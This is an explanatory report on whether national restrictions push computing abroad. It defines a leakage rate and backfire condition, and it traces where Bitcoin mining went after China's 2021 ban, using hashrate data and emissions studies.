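# Do National Restrictions Move Computing Elsewhere? Bitcoin Mining, Data Centers and Frontier AI

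## What does it mean for a restriction to displace an activity?

Governments have restricted large-scale computing by banning Bitcoin mining, halting approvals of data centers where electricity was short, limiting exports of advanced chips, and writing rules for the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these restrictions apply only within the country that imposes them, so the computing may continue elsewhere. If a country bans an activity and the same work moves abroad, the country loses the investment and jobs, and the harm it feared may be as large as before.

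In the United States, voters of both parties have turned against data centers, and Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, raises the possibility that the big technology companies will look to Latin America for more accommodating hosts. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that unless governments coordinate, mobile firms may respond to a tax on data centers by training and running their models in another state or country. Both forecasts are plausible, but checking them against what firms did requires establishing what moved and what would have happened without the restriction or tax.

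### Compute, data centers, training and inference

"Compute" means the hardware and running time used to train or operate AI models or to mine Bitcoin. In Bitcoin mining, machines compete to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the winner earns new coins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word a little more broadly, to include software and buildings as well.

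AI chips are high-end processors for AI work in data centers. The best-known kind, the graphics processing unit (GPU), was originally made for drawing images but suits AI because it performs many calculations at once. A data center houses large numbers of servers, the computers that hold these chips, and links them in a network. Its owner may use the servers or rent them out, and *Compute at Scale* (2023) notes that customers sometimes rent them out in turn through cloud services. Cloud customers need only a connection, so someone in one country can run work on chips in another. This is called remote access.

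To train a model, a developer feeds it examples and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it performs well. Training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes a great deal of hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) estimates that a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report, would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips, then the cutting edge, running for 90 days. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests. Running a model takes much less compute than training it, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, although a developer may run many copies at once.

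### What counts as displacement

A restriction displaces an activity when it stops the activity in one jurisdiction and the activity takes place in another as a result.

Writing on AI uses looser terms than this. Sastry and colleagues call the movement of activities to less regulated places "regulatory flight". *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) uses the same phrase for organizations that choose not to develop a technology in a strict region, whether or not they build it elsewhere. OpenAI has warned of "regulatory arbitrage" that would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports this reasoning and disputes it. When any of these phrases appears in a policy debate, it helps to ask what is physically supposed to move, and where. The answer is often one of the following, some of which are not displacement.

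Rerouted growth is the outcome closest to displacement. Suppose a city imposes a moratorium, a temporary halt to new approvals, and a company puts its next data center in a neighboring country. No machine has moved, and the data centers already in the city keep running, so "the industry left" would be a poor description. But the restriction did cause the new data center abroad, so any count of the restriction's effects should include it, provided that the count at home also includes the data center the city would otherwise have had.

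A company can also move only its legal seat. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that governments might court AI business with light rules, much as Ireland's low corporate tax rates persuaded multinational corporations to make their legal home there. Such a move may shift tax revenue and legal responsibility without moving any chips or engineers.

Withdrawing a product from a market is a different case. When a company switches off its chatbot in one country, people there lose the service, but the company continues developing the model wherever it already did, and activity need not increase anywhere else.

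Then there is covert continuation at home. If operators hide from the authorities, official figures show a fall that did not fully occur, and an observer who sees growth abroad in the same months may conclude that the activity emigrated. Climate researchers draw a similar line between effects inside and outside a border. In the IPCC's *Annex I Glossary*, leakage involves a displacement of environmental impact, whereas a "rebound effect" is an offset within the same jurisdiction. (Rebound comes from changes in prices and consumption and not from concealment, so the parallel is only about geography.)

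Last, some growth abroad would have happened even without the restriction. Cheap power or rising local demand can increase computing in one country while a neighbor tightens its rules. Most of the difficulty in measuring displacement comes from this case.

Displacement rarely moves everything. Chips, computing jobs, staff and companies can each move separately. A developer can send a training job to rented chips overseas in an afternoon and keep its whole workforce at home. A firm can ship its machines abroad and run them from its old office. Engineers can take jobs in another country while the data centers they use stay where they are. Inputs also differ greatly in how easily they move. Sastry and colleagues observe that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, while chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain. A restriction may also displace something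 other than computing. In Sastry and colleagues' example of regulatory flight, US controls on chip exports encourage the creation of an advanced chip supply chain without American inputs, so manufacturing would move.

The same ambiguity arises in climate policy. *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, a brief from the American research institute Resources for the Future, distinguishes carbon leakage from the leakage of production and of investment. A factory that moves to a cleaner site takes its production with it but may emit less than before. The brief objects that people treat all three as one thing because an environmental argument then seems to justify protecting domestic industry.

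### The leakage rate and the backfire condition

The standard measure of displacement also comes from climate policy. The European Commission uses the term "carbon leakage" for the transfer of emissions that occurs when strict climate policies lead companies to relocate production to countries with weaker limits. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2007), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them.

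The same ratio works for computing. Call it the leakage rate, *L*:

*L* = increase in activity elsewhere caused by the restriction ÷ reduction in activity at home

If a restriction reduces an activity at home by *R*, the activity increases elsewhere by *L* × *R*, so the worldwide reduction is *R*(1 − *L*). This reduction is the full *R* when *L* = 0 and zero when *L* = 1, because all of the lost activity has then moved elsewhere.

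The amount of activity is usually not what a government cares about, though. It cares about some harm that the activity does, and a unit of activity may do more or less harm in its new location. Let each unit do harm *h* at home and *k* abroad. The restriction removes *R* × *h* of harm at home and adds *L* × *R* × *k* abroad. Total harm rises when the second quantity exceeds the first, and since *R* appears on both sides it drops out:

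the restriction backfires when *L* × *k* > *h*

Suppose a restriction stops 100 units of activity at home and 60 reappear abroad, so the leakage rate *L* is 0.6. If each unit does one unit of harm at home and two abroad, perhaps because the electricity there comes from coal, the restriction removes 100 units of harm at home and adds 120 abroad. Total harm rises by 20 even though total activity falls by 40. When harm per unit is twice as high abroad, any leakage rate above 0.5 raises total harm. If harm per unit were the same in both places, *L* would have to exceed 1.

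The IPCC's ratio counts emissions, so it already includes the difference between *h* and *k*, which matters when comparing figures across fields. In the example, leakage is 0.6 by activity and 1.2 by harm. Resources for the Future describes the worst case of carbon leakage as one in which emissions elsewhere rise by more than they fall at home, which is the backfire condition applied to climate.

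The right value of *k* depends on the restriction's purpose. If a city halts data centers because its grid is near its limit, a server in another country puts no load on that grid, so the moratorium can succeed even with a leakage rate of 1. If a government wants to lower worldwide emissions, a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so *k* depends on the power plants at the new site. AI models that could do serious damage might harm the restricting country from anywhere, and a permissive jurisdiction may require fewer precautions. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that strict oversight by one country alone would also push malicious actors and high-risk projects toward places with less scrutiny. If that is right, the compute that moves could carry a large share of the danger even when *L* is low.

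Below the backfire point, leakage is a matter of degree, but it may reduce a policy's political support more than it reduces the policy's benefit. Resources for the Future describes a hypothetical policy that cuts emissions by 100 tons in one country while they rise by 95 tons in another. The net benefit is 5 tons, and hardly any policymaker would want such a policy. If emissions elsewhere rise by only 20 or 30 tons, most of the benefit remains, but the policy can still be defeated if debate focuses on the fact that leakage exists.

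The word "leakage" can mislead because it suggests a small, accidental loss. An IPCC report, *Land Use, Land-Use Change and Forestry*, cautions that the flows can be large and predictable. UN-REDD's *Leakage*, a glossary entry from the United Nations program on forests, also allows for positive leakage, in which good practice spreads beyond the project that introduced it. For computing, the equivalent would be a rule that other countries copy, or that a company follows everywhere because one standard is simpler than two. If activity abroad falls as a result, *L* is negative.

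A restriction can also raise *L* without anyone relocating, by lowering prices. The IPCC describes this second channel for fossil fuels: when some countries burn less, the world price falls and others burn more. Something similar could happen with AI chips. Sastry and colleagues describe the supply of these chips as highly inelastic, meaning that output responds little to price. If one country's data centers stop buying, factories would still make nearly as many chips, and buyers elsewhere may take them at a somewhat lower price.

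### The comparison nobody can observe

Both parts of the leakage rate are differences between what happened and what would have happened without the restriction. What would have happened can't be observed, so it has to be estimated. The definition in an earlier IPCC glossary relies on such an estimate, because it counts only the increase in unconstrained countries above their "baseline levels".

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion drawn from the same public statistics. Suppose a country with 100 units of computing bans it and drops to zero, while its neighbor grows from 50 units to 110. A before-and-after comparison gives a leakage rate of 60 ÷ 100, or 0.6. But suppose that without the ban, cheap power would still have brought the neighbor to 90 units, and the first country's industry would have shrunk to 80. The ban then caused an increase of 20 units next door and a reduction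 of 80 at home, so the leakage rate is 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. If each unit does twice as much harm next door, the first rate implies that the ban increased total harm, while the second implies that it reduced total harm by half of what it removed at home.

Resources for the Future lists reasons unrelated to climate policy why production and investment shift, such as growing demand in other regions. Producers who expect a limit may also expand before it takes effect, which makes the last year before the restriction a bad guide to normal activity. It is easier to compare activity before and after a sudden nationwide ban, such as China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining, than before and after a slow tightening, because fewer other things have time to change.

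Economists have studied this problem in industries with far better records than computing. In *Challenges in the Measurement of Leakage Risk*, Fowlie and Reguant (2018) break the foreign increase in emissions into three factors: how much foreign producers make, how strongly their output responds to the cost of the domestic policy, and how much they emit per unit. The last factor corresponds to *k*, and the relevant figure is the one for the producers who would expand, which may differ greatly from their country's average. The response of output is even harder to estimate. Researchers often infer it from trade flows, but Fowlie and Reguant warn that this overstates leakage when foreign production changes by less than trade does. Estimates for data centers could be too high for the same reason, because a displaced customer who rents chips abroad may only be outbidding another customer for them,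 so that the job moves without increasing the total amount of computing there.

Fowlie, Reguant and a colleague estimated how imports and exports respond to domestic energy costs, running close to 200 plausible versions of the calculation for each. The direction of the effect was consistent, but its size depended substantially on how they set up the equation. They had detailed US industry and trade data, whereas customs offices don't record computing jobs that cross a border over a network.

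In climate policy, models that predict leakage usually give higher rates than studies that look for it afterward, according to a Resources for the Future brief. The brief adds that vague claims about leakage can justify many interventions, some of which go well beyond what climate policy needs. Companies facing a new rule have an interest in predicting that activity will move elsewhere, and so do governments that want to host them.

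## Where did Bitcoin mining go after China banned it in 2021?

About six months after China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, global mining had returned to roughly its previous level. The United States gained the most mining. Kazakhstan also gained quickly but then ran short of electricity. A good deal of mining continued secretly in China.

### The measures of 2021

The ban came in stages, so sources date it differently. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (Estecahandy, 2023) reports that Beijing announced the ban in May 2021 and that it took effect in September. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (Ju, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) dates it from May 15. Researchers at the University of Cambridge date the crackdown to June, when the machines went offline.

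More than one Chinese authority was involved in the ban. In July 2021 the Cambridge researchers attributed it to the government's Financial Stability and Development Committee, while Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, from November 2025, attributes it to the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body. Provinces also carried out their own closures. An interviewee whose company was installing machines in North America told The Information at the time that several provinces were starting to announce shutdowns formally, and that Chinese miners were selling their equipment or moving it to places like Kazakhstan.

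Beijing cited financial stability and energy conservation as reasons for the ban. It also called mining "extremely harmful" to its goal of carbon neutrality, as Morris (2022) reported in *Fortune*. Estecahandy adds that, at the time, coal prices were rising sharply and the government was tightening control over electronic payments.

### Hashrate before and after the ban

Hashrate is the number of guesses at the mining puzzle that all miners together make each second. The usual unit is the exahash per second (EH/s), which is a billion billion guesses per second. The most complete record of where miners made those guesses in 2021 is a map by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research center at the University of Cambridge's business school.

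China's share of world hashrate was already falling before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). Over the same period, the US share rose from 4.1% to 16.8% and Kazakhstan's from 1.4% to 8.2%. Assuming that China would have kept its April share without a ban therefore probably overstates the ban's effect. Chinese miners were also used to moving. In 2020, Sichuan's share of the country's mining rose from 14.9% at the start of the rainy season to 61.1% at its peak, as miners left Xinjiang for cheap hydropower.

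In June 2021 the network lost 38% of its hashrate. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) notes that this roughly matched China's earlier share, as if Chinese miners had all stopped at once. Hashrate reached a low of 57.47 EH/s on June 27, though single-day readings are noisy because analysts infer hashrate from how fast miners find new blocks of transactions, which depends partly on luck. By early September hashrate had risen as much as 55% from its level in early July, and a vice president of BIT Mining told Fortune (2021) that Chinese miners might already be switching their machines back on overseas. The network reached 193.64 EH/s on December 21, close to its level before the ban, and set a record of 248.11 EH/s in February 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

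Cambridge's estimates of each country's share of world hashrate were as follows.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| Canada | below 4.6% | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| China | 46% | about 0% | 21.1% |

Canada has no exact figure for April because Rauchs listed only the top five countries, ending with Iran at 4.6%. Cambridge later made few changes to these numbers. It first put Russia's August share at 11% and seven months later at 11.23%, a difference that may be only rounding. According to its *Change Log*, in October 2021 it also removed Hong Kong and Macau from the Chinese provincial data and relabeled the country as mainland China.

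Most of the increase in the United States' share of mining between April and August can be explained by the drop in China's share, without any machines moving to the United States. If China's 46% had vanished and no other country had added a machine, every other country's share would have grown by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.54, or about 1.85. The United States would have gone from 16.8% to 31% and Kazakhstan from 8.2% to 15%. Their reported shares in August were only a few points higher.

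Absolute figures are better evidence of growth abroad. US hashrate grew by about 10 EH/s between January and June 2021, from 15.74 to 26.18, before many displaced machines could have arrived. It grew by about 45 EH/s over the next seven months, reaching 70.97 by January 2022. Relocated Chinese machines would produce that pattern, but so would new ones. The company in The Information's interview planned to add 100,000 new machines in North America within a year. At 100 trillion guesses per second each, those machines would add 10 EH/s.

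### How Cambridge located the miners

Most miners join a pool, which combines the computing power, or hashrate, of many participants and shares out the rewards. The pool's server records each miner's internet address, which usually indicates a country. Cooperating pools added up their hashrate by country and sent the totals, without the addresses, to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The Centre's *Methodology* page puts this sample at between 32% and 38% of world hashrate. The Centre combined the totals and assumed that the rest of the network had the same geographic distribution.

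Some apparent movements may come from changes in which mining pools supplied data. Foundry, which mainly serves North America, joined the sample in February 2021, and this may have raised the US share and lowered China's shortly before the ban. ViaBTC supplied no data after November 2021. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) describes ViaBTC as having many Russian miners. Cambridge found the fall in Russia's share by January 2022 counterintuitive and suggested that political risk had put miners off, but the loss of ViaBTC's data may explain part of the fall.

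IP addresses can also mislead, because a miner who connects through a virtual private network (VPN) or another proxy server appears to be wherever that server is. In August 2021, Cambridge's map showed Ireland and Germany with a combined share of about 9% of world hashrate, although Cambridge knew of no meaningful mining in either country.

This weakness matters most for China. Its reported hashrate was effectively zero in July and August 2021, then 30.47 EH/s in September, or 22.29% of the world total. Cambridge doubts that so much mining could have returned in a month, because finding or building hidden sites on that scale takes longer. It thinks many Chinese miners more likely kept working through the summer behind foreign proxies, then switched to proxies inside China, which show a Chinese address, as the shock of the ban wore off. They had a financial reason to switch, because a distant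 server delays a miner's results and a late block may earn nothing.

Cambridge's own numbers support this reading. Dividing a country's hashrate by its share gives the hashrate of the whole network, which rose by 16 EH/s, from about 121 in August to 137 in September. China's reported hashrate rose by almost twice that. Even if all the network's growth was in China, more than 14 EH/s of China's September hashrate must already have been running in August but attributed to other countries, unless miners elsewhere switched off that much capacity or shipped it to China within weeks. So some of the mining that seemed to have left China had continued there covertly, and the August shares of other countries are too high.

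### Kazakhstan's boom and restrictions

Companies had been mining on an industrial scale in Kazakhstan since 2017, mostly in the north, where coal plants produced surplus electricity. After China announced its ban, trucks carried mining machines across the border into Kazakhstan. The head of sales at one of the main Kazakh mining companies told Estecahandy, who spent three months doing fieldwork in the country, that dozens of calls came each day from owners in China looking for somewhere to plug in their machines. Kazakhstan's hashrate peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October 2021.

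Kazakhstan's grid could not handle the added demand from miners. National electricity consumption rose 8% in 2021, compared with the usual 1% or 2%, and total demand for power in the first ten months was 1,500 megawatts higher than a year earlier. The strain was worst in the south, which depends on lines from the north that cannot carry enough power. Unregistered miners added to the strain by setting up where the grid operator had not planned for them; one student described a party in a three-bedroom apartment in Almaty where two of the rooms were full of running mining machines. Power outages forced miners to suspend work in late 2021. In early January 2022, the government shut down the internet for a week during political unrest, which stopped mining again, and on January 25 a blackout hit the south of the country, along with Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan, for about twelve hours. Estecahandy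 blames mining for speeding up the network's breakdown, but stresses that the power stations and lines were already obsolete.

Kazakhstan's government raised taxes on mining and asked most miners to stop. In February 2022 police and energy officials closed sites with a combined capacity of 202 megawatts in five days. By mid-March the authorities had announced the closure of 106 mining farms, 51 of them by force. Some belonged to companies linked to allies or relatives of the former president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, so the campaign also served his successor politically. One owner of small farms had registered them and paid the special electricity tax in 2021, but officials still told her to stop. A policeman said they had found her through her declaration, while undeclared farms she knew of kept running.

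A law in force since April 2023 allows mining but requires licenses for both the site and the machines. Miners must also put at least 55% of the coins they produce through services in the country's financial center. Some foreign companies had already given up on the country. An employee of a Western firm whose site the police had closed told Estecahandy that the firm would not return.

Kazakhstan's share of world hashrate fell from 18.1% in August 2021 to 13.2% in January 2022, even though its hashrate rose from about 22 EH/s to 24.79 EH/s, because the rest of the network grew faster. According to Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026), the country still had about 22 EH/s in January 2026, but that was only 2.1% of the world total. For most of this period, then, Kazakhstan lost share mainly because new capacity went elsewhere. By mid-2026 its hashrate had fallen to about 15 EH/s,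 and it was no longer in the top ten. Philpot attributes the decline to electricity rationing, forced coin sales and the pursuit of illegal operators.

### The United States, and the data since 2022

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's map stops at January 2022, but the center surveyed mining companies in 2024. The 49 that completed the questionnaire had a combined 268 EH/s, or 48% of the network's hashrate. The United States had 75.4% of their activity and Canada, in second place, had 7.1%, according to the center's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). The US figure is probably too high, according to the report, because American companies were much more willing to take part. The survey gathered no data on China.

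The survey does give a rough minimum, however. Since 75.4% of 48% is 36%, the American sites of these companies alone must have had around 36% of world hashrate in June 2024. (The figure is approximate because Cambridge weighted the answers by electricity use.)

The main source for later years is Luxor, a company that sells services and equipment to miners and publishes quarterly estimates on its site, Hashrate Index. In *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), Luxor estimated that the United States had 37.8% of global hashrate in October 2025. That is barely above the minimum from the Cambridge survey, so either the survey reached nearly every large American miner, the US share fell after mid-2024, or Luxor's estimate is somewhat low.

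Luxor's method differs from Cambridge's. Hashrate Index's *2024 Year in Review* (2025) objects to maps based on IP addresses because a miner may log in to a pool from somewhere other than the mine. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) says Luxor combines pool data with data on the trade in mining machines and on which firmware, the software built into the machines, miners are adopting. The extra evidence should make it harder for miners to hide their location behind a proxy, but the estimates depend on how Luxor weights each kind. The sources differ most over Russia, whose share was 4.7% on Cambridge's map in January 2022, 2.3% in Cambridge's 2024 survey (though Cambridge thought the true figure was much higher) and 15.5% in Luxor's estimate for October 2025. Comparisons between the two series are therefore only approximate.

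### Mining in China since the ban

In October 2025 Luxor ranked China third in the world, with 14.1% of hashrate, or about 145 EH/s. CryptoQuant, a firm that analyzes blockchain data, told Reuters that 15% to 20% of world capacity was operating there. Mining in China probably never fell to zero, although Reuters described a comeback from zero. TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) argues that mining never entirely left the country and only moved off the grid.

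If Cambridge and Luxor are both roughly right, China's share of Bitcoin mining was smaller in October 2025 than in January 2022, but its hashrate had more than tripled, from about 40 EH/s to 145 EH/s. That was nearly as much as the whole world's hashrate in January 2021, about 149 EH/s. Newer machines make more guesses for the same electricity, so the number of machines and their power use may have grown less.

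Company accounts and interviews also suggest that mining in China has grown again. Canaan, the second-largest maker of mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, and a person with knowledge of its sales told Reuters that the figure passed 50% in the second quarter of 2025. Part of that rise may reflect weaker sales elsewhere, since Canaan said that tariff uncertainty had disrupted its US sales, and lower US revenue raises China's share even if Chinese sales are flat. Making and selling the machines remains legal in China. A miner in Xinjiang who had started in late 2024 told Reuters that new projects were under construction there, using power that the region could not send elsewhere. Some local governments had also built too many data centers and had spare electricity and computing power.

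Officials seem to have tolerated remote mines that avoided publicity. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, also attributes this tolerance to favoritism toward people close to the Communist Party. In December 2025 the central government began inspections in Xinjiang after some operators advertised their mines on social media. Jack Kong, who runs the chipmaker Nano Labs, wrote that the Bitcoin network had lost about 100 EH/s of hashrate in a day and that at least 400,000 machines had shut down. An industry source gave Harper the same hashrate figure, and another estimated that as many as 500,000 machines had shut down.

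The lasting loss was probably much smaller. TheEnergyMag compared the hashrate that each pool reported and found the steepest drops at pools serving North America, where miners had cut their power use during a cold snap that weekend. Pools of Chinese origin lost about 100 EH/s in total, but they have customers around the world, and most recovered within days. Only SpiderPool stayed down, by about 20 EH/s. Some miners in Xinjiang may have switched off during the inspections and quietly restarted, so more machines may have stopped briefly than the later totals suggest. Luxor's next estimate also showed a loss of 20 EH/s, from 145 to 125, but it is not fully independent evidence because Luxor uses pool data too.

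China's hashrate has continued to fall since, to about 120 EH/s in the second-quarter update for 2026 and 115 EH/s in the third. Its share in the third quarter was 12.2%, behind the United States at 36.7% and Russia at 17.2%. Low profits, rather than enforcement, could account for the decline between those quarters, because Bitcoin's price had halved since October 2025 and unprofitable machines were going offline everywhere. China lost about 4% of its hashrate over that period, while the whole network lost 6.3%. Over a full year, however, China was the only one of the three largest mining countries to shrink, which Philpot attributes to continuing enforcement in Xinjiang.

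## Why did mining move so readily, and did the ban backfire?

Mining moved readily because, under Bitcoin's payment rules, the remaining miners earn more whenever others stop. Researchers disagree about whether the move increased worldwide carbon emissions. The evidence for an increase is weak, and the ban achieved at least some of its aims within China.

### Fixed rewards and free entry

Bitcoin's software issues new coins at a nearly fixed rate, however many machines are mining. It aims for one block of transactions every ten minutes. About every two weeks, it adjusts the mining difficulty, which is the average number of guesses needed to find a block, to keep that pace. *A Mean Field Games Model for Cryptocurrency Mining* (2019) explains that a miner's chance of earning a block's reward is proportional to its share of total hashrate.

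Suppose 100 identical machines share a reward of 100 a day, and each costs 1 a day to own and run. Each machine earns just enough to cover its cost, so nobody has a reason to enter or leave. A ban then switches off 40 machines. At first the other 60 still earn 1 each, because fewer guesses at the old difficulty produce blocks more slowly, and the daily payout drops to 60. Once the difficulty falls, the payout returns to 100 and each of the 60 machines earns about 1.67. The extra profit attracts new machines in countries that allow mining, and each arrival lowers the earnings per machine. Entry stops when 100 machines are running again and each earns 1. New machines abroad have replaced all 40, so the leakage rate is 1.

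Economists call this process free entry. When all miners have the same costs, it makes total spending equal total reward, according to *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2021). If the remaining sites are more expensive, the same reward supports fewer machines. If each new machine cost 1.25 a day, entry would stop at 80 machines, only 20 of the 40 would reappear, and the leakage rate would be 0.5. Miners had presumably taken many of the cheapest sites already, so some machines probably would not reappear.

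Idle machines speed up the recovery. *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (2026) points out that the price of hardware affects the decision to enter the business, but not the decision to switch on a machine already bought. A miner in Xinjiang with a warehouse of idle machines needed a site where mining would cover shipping, hosting and electricity, while a new investor also had to recover the purchase price.

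This happened in 2021. The Block's *It hasn't been this easy to mine bitcoin since January 2020* (2021) reports that difficulty fell by nearly 28% on July 3, its largest drop ever, and was 45% below its May peak by mid-July. A machine that kept running would therefore mine, on average, about 1.8 times as many bitcoin as in May. Fred Thiel, chief executive of the American mining company Marathon Digital, told The Information that the crackdown was "good for us" because fewer miners were sharing the 900 bitcoin issued each day.

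A fall in Bitcoin's price could stop the recovery. If the reward in the example lost 40% of its value, the 60 remaining machines would earn 1 each and nobody would add more. But a price fall with some other cause would have driven out machines even without a ban, so this loss of machines counts as an effect of the ban only if the ban caused the price fall. Fortune reported that by early September 2021 the price had regained more than half of its loss since April, so any such effect that year was short-lived or small.

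A shortage of machines, or of places to plug them in, would slow the recovery of hashrate but not prevent it. After China's ban, space was what ran short. *Bitcoin electricity consumption* (Neumueller, 2023) cites evidence that even new-generation machines sat in warehouses because data centers had no room for them. This helps explain why hashrate took about six months to recover, longer than the two months that *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) calls a conservative assumption.

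### Machines that travel easily

Mining equipment is easy to move, which helped miners pursue higher earnings abroad. Many operators keep their machines in shipping containers so they can relocate quickly if the rules change. Ibañez and colleagues add that mining takes little labor and doesn't always need a grid connection. Miners also don't need customers nearby, because the network pays the same reward everywhere and bitcoin buyers don't care where a coin came from. Energy makes up around half of a miner's costs, so cheap power can justify moving a long way.

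Customs records show that mining equipment left China after the ban. George, Han and Salvo (2026), in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, compared trade in mining equipment with trade in similar electronics before and after the ban. China's exports of mining equipment to the main mining countries rose by 30% relative to the similar products, mostly because of shipments to the United States. US imports of mining machines rose by 58% by the same kind of comparison, and the machines went mainly to states that already had large mines, such as Texas and Georgia. The rise in US imports peaked several months after the ban, which suggests that American demand drove it and that Chinese owners were not just selling off idle stock. Some machines were resold on the way, and Estecahandy found a boom in processor resales within Kazakhstan.

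### Worldwide emissions

If all the banned mining reappears elsewhere, a ban backfires whenever the electricity there is dirtier. An early estimate in *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues, 2022) suggested that it was dirtier. They matched the Cambridge map of miners to the average carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity in each place. Bitcoin's average rose 17%, from 478 grams in 2020 to 558 grams in August 2021, and the renewable share of its electricity fell from 41.6% to 25.1%. Miners had lost the hydropower of Sichuan and Yunnan, and many now used electricity from Kazakhstan's inefficient coal plants.

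The 17% increase is in emissions per unit of electricity, so total emissions would still have fallen if miners had cut their electricity use by more than about 14%. De Vries and colleagues put demand at about 13 gigawatts in both May and August, which implies that total emissions rose. But the network's hashrate was about a quarter lower in August, so demand had probably fallen too, unless miners had brought back much less efficient machines. And if some miners were still running on Sichuan's summer hydropower that month but using foreign internet addresses to hide their location, actual emissions per unit of electricity were lower than the estimate.

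The increase looks smaller over a longer period. *A deep dive into Bitcoin's environmental impact* (Neumueller, 2022) gives averages of 491 grams for 2020 and 532 for 2021, a rise of 8%, and 507 grams for January 2022. Neumueller still concludes that the ban made Bitcoin's footprint worse. The investment firm CoinShares disagrees. According to *Bitcoin's Carbon Footprint Revisited* (2023), it thinks the ban's main effect was to end the seasonal swing between hydropower and coal.

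Forecasts of how the ban would affect emissions depend heavily on where miners are assumed to go. Sang and colleagues, whose work Ibañez and colleagues review, modeled two scenarios for China's ban. If the displaced mining spread across other countries in proportion to their existing mining, emissions from cryptocurrency mining would fall by 0.2%. If miners chose destinations by electricity price and by the time and cost of shipping, emissions would rise by 4.4%, because many would go to Central Asia, which relies on coal and gas. Kazakhstan did attract miners, but the United States gained far more, which counts against the second scenario. Ibañez and colleagues also doubt that shipping matters so much, because miners replace their machines every few years and must then choose where to put the new ones.

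Their model uses the proportional rule and assumes that all of the banned hashrate reappears. A ban therefore raises emissions when the country's mining is cleaner than the average elsewhere and cuts them when it is dirtier. A Canadian ban would add 2.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 5.6% of the network's emissions, while a ban in Kazakhstan would remove 3.4 million. They estimate that a new ban in China, on the mining that remained after 2021, would cut emissions by 2.1 million tonnes. Within China, a ban in coal-dependent Xinjiang would cut emissions and one in Sichuan would raise them.

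Ibañez and colleagues also modeled partial and coordinated bans. A ban that stops only half of a country's mining has about half the effect, whether good or bad. Coordination doesn't help if the participating countries have clean electricity. A ban across the European Union would raise emissions by about 523,000 tonnes a year because miners would leave for countries with dirtier power.

These studies assign miners the average emissions of the local electricity supply, but the effect on emissions depends more on which power plants change their output when miners arrive or leave. George and colleagues studied this by comparing electricity records from China's four main mining provinces with those from its other provinces before and after May 2021. Monthly electricity use in the four fell by a combined 4,679 gigawatt-hours, or 0.59% of China's total, and the drop in fossil-fuel generation cut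 national emissions by about 0.35%. Even in Yunnan, which gets over 80% of its electricity from renewables, the drop was in fossil generation. When miners leave such a province, its dams keep running and supply other customers, who then need less coal power. Large new dams that opened in 2021 complicate the comparison, but fossil generation also fell in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, where hydropower capacity hardly changed.

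In the United States, electricity use in the five main mining states rose by a combined 2,078 gigawatt-hours a month. Old coal plants there ran 1.8 hours longer each day, while newer coal plants and gas plants did not increase their output. Analyzing the two countries together, George and colleagues estimate that the American increase offset 31% of China's reduction in electricity use and 37% of its reduction in fossil generation. Dividing their separate estimates for the United States by those for China gives higher rates, about 44% and 54%, but these are still well below the 100% above which the ban would have backfired.

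However, the calculation leaves out the rest of the world. It implies a net saving of about 56 terawatt-hours a year, more than half of the 95.5 that Neumueller estimates the whole Bitcoin network used in 2022. The saving includes other cryptocurrencies, but Bitcoin's own electricity use rose slightly between 2021 and 2022, which is hard to reconcile with such a large saving. Either miners in other countries used enough extra electricity to offset much of the saving, or the Chinese figure includes cuts by other industries.

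Kazakhstan alone could not have canceled the ban's carbon saving, because that would have taken nearly 5 gigawatts of extra fossil power running continuously, about three times the growth in the country's entire demand in 2021. The true leakage rate was probably well above a third, so the ban may have saved little carbon in the long run. But a worldwide increase in emissions would require more growth in other countries than anyone has documented.

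### China's aims at home

A ban can fail globally and still achieve a domestic aim. China's energy targets apply to electricity used in China, so a mine in Texas doesn't count against them. Under its dual control policy, Beijing sets each province targets for total energy consumption and for energy used per unit of economic output. Mining makes both harder to meet because it uses a lot of power and, in the planning commission's view, contributes little to the economy. Inner Mongolia told miners to leave in March 2021 after the central government admonished it for missing its targets, Sixth Tone reported. That September, the planning commission began judging governments' energy-saving performance partly on whether they prohibited new mines, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

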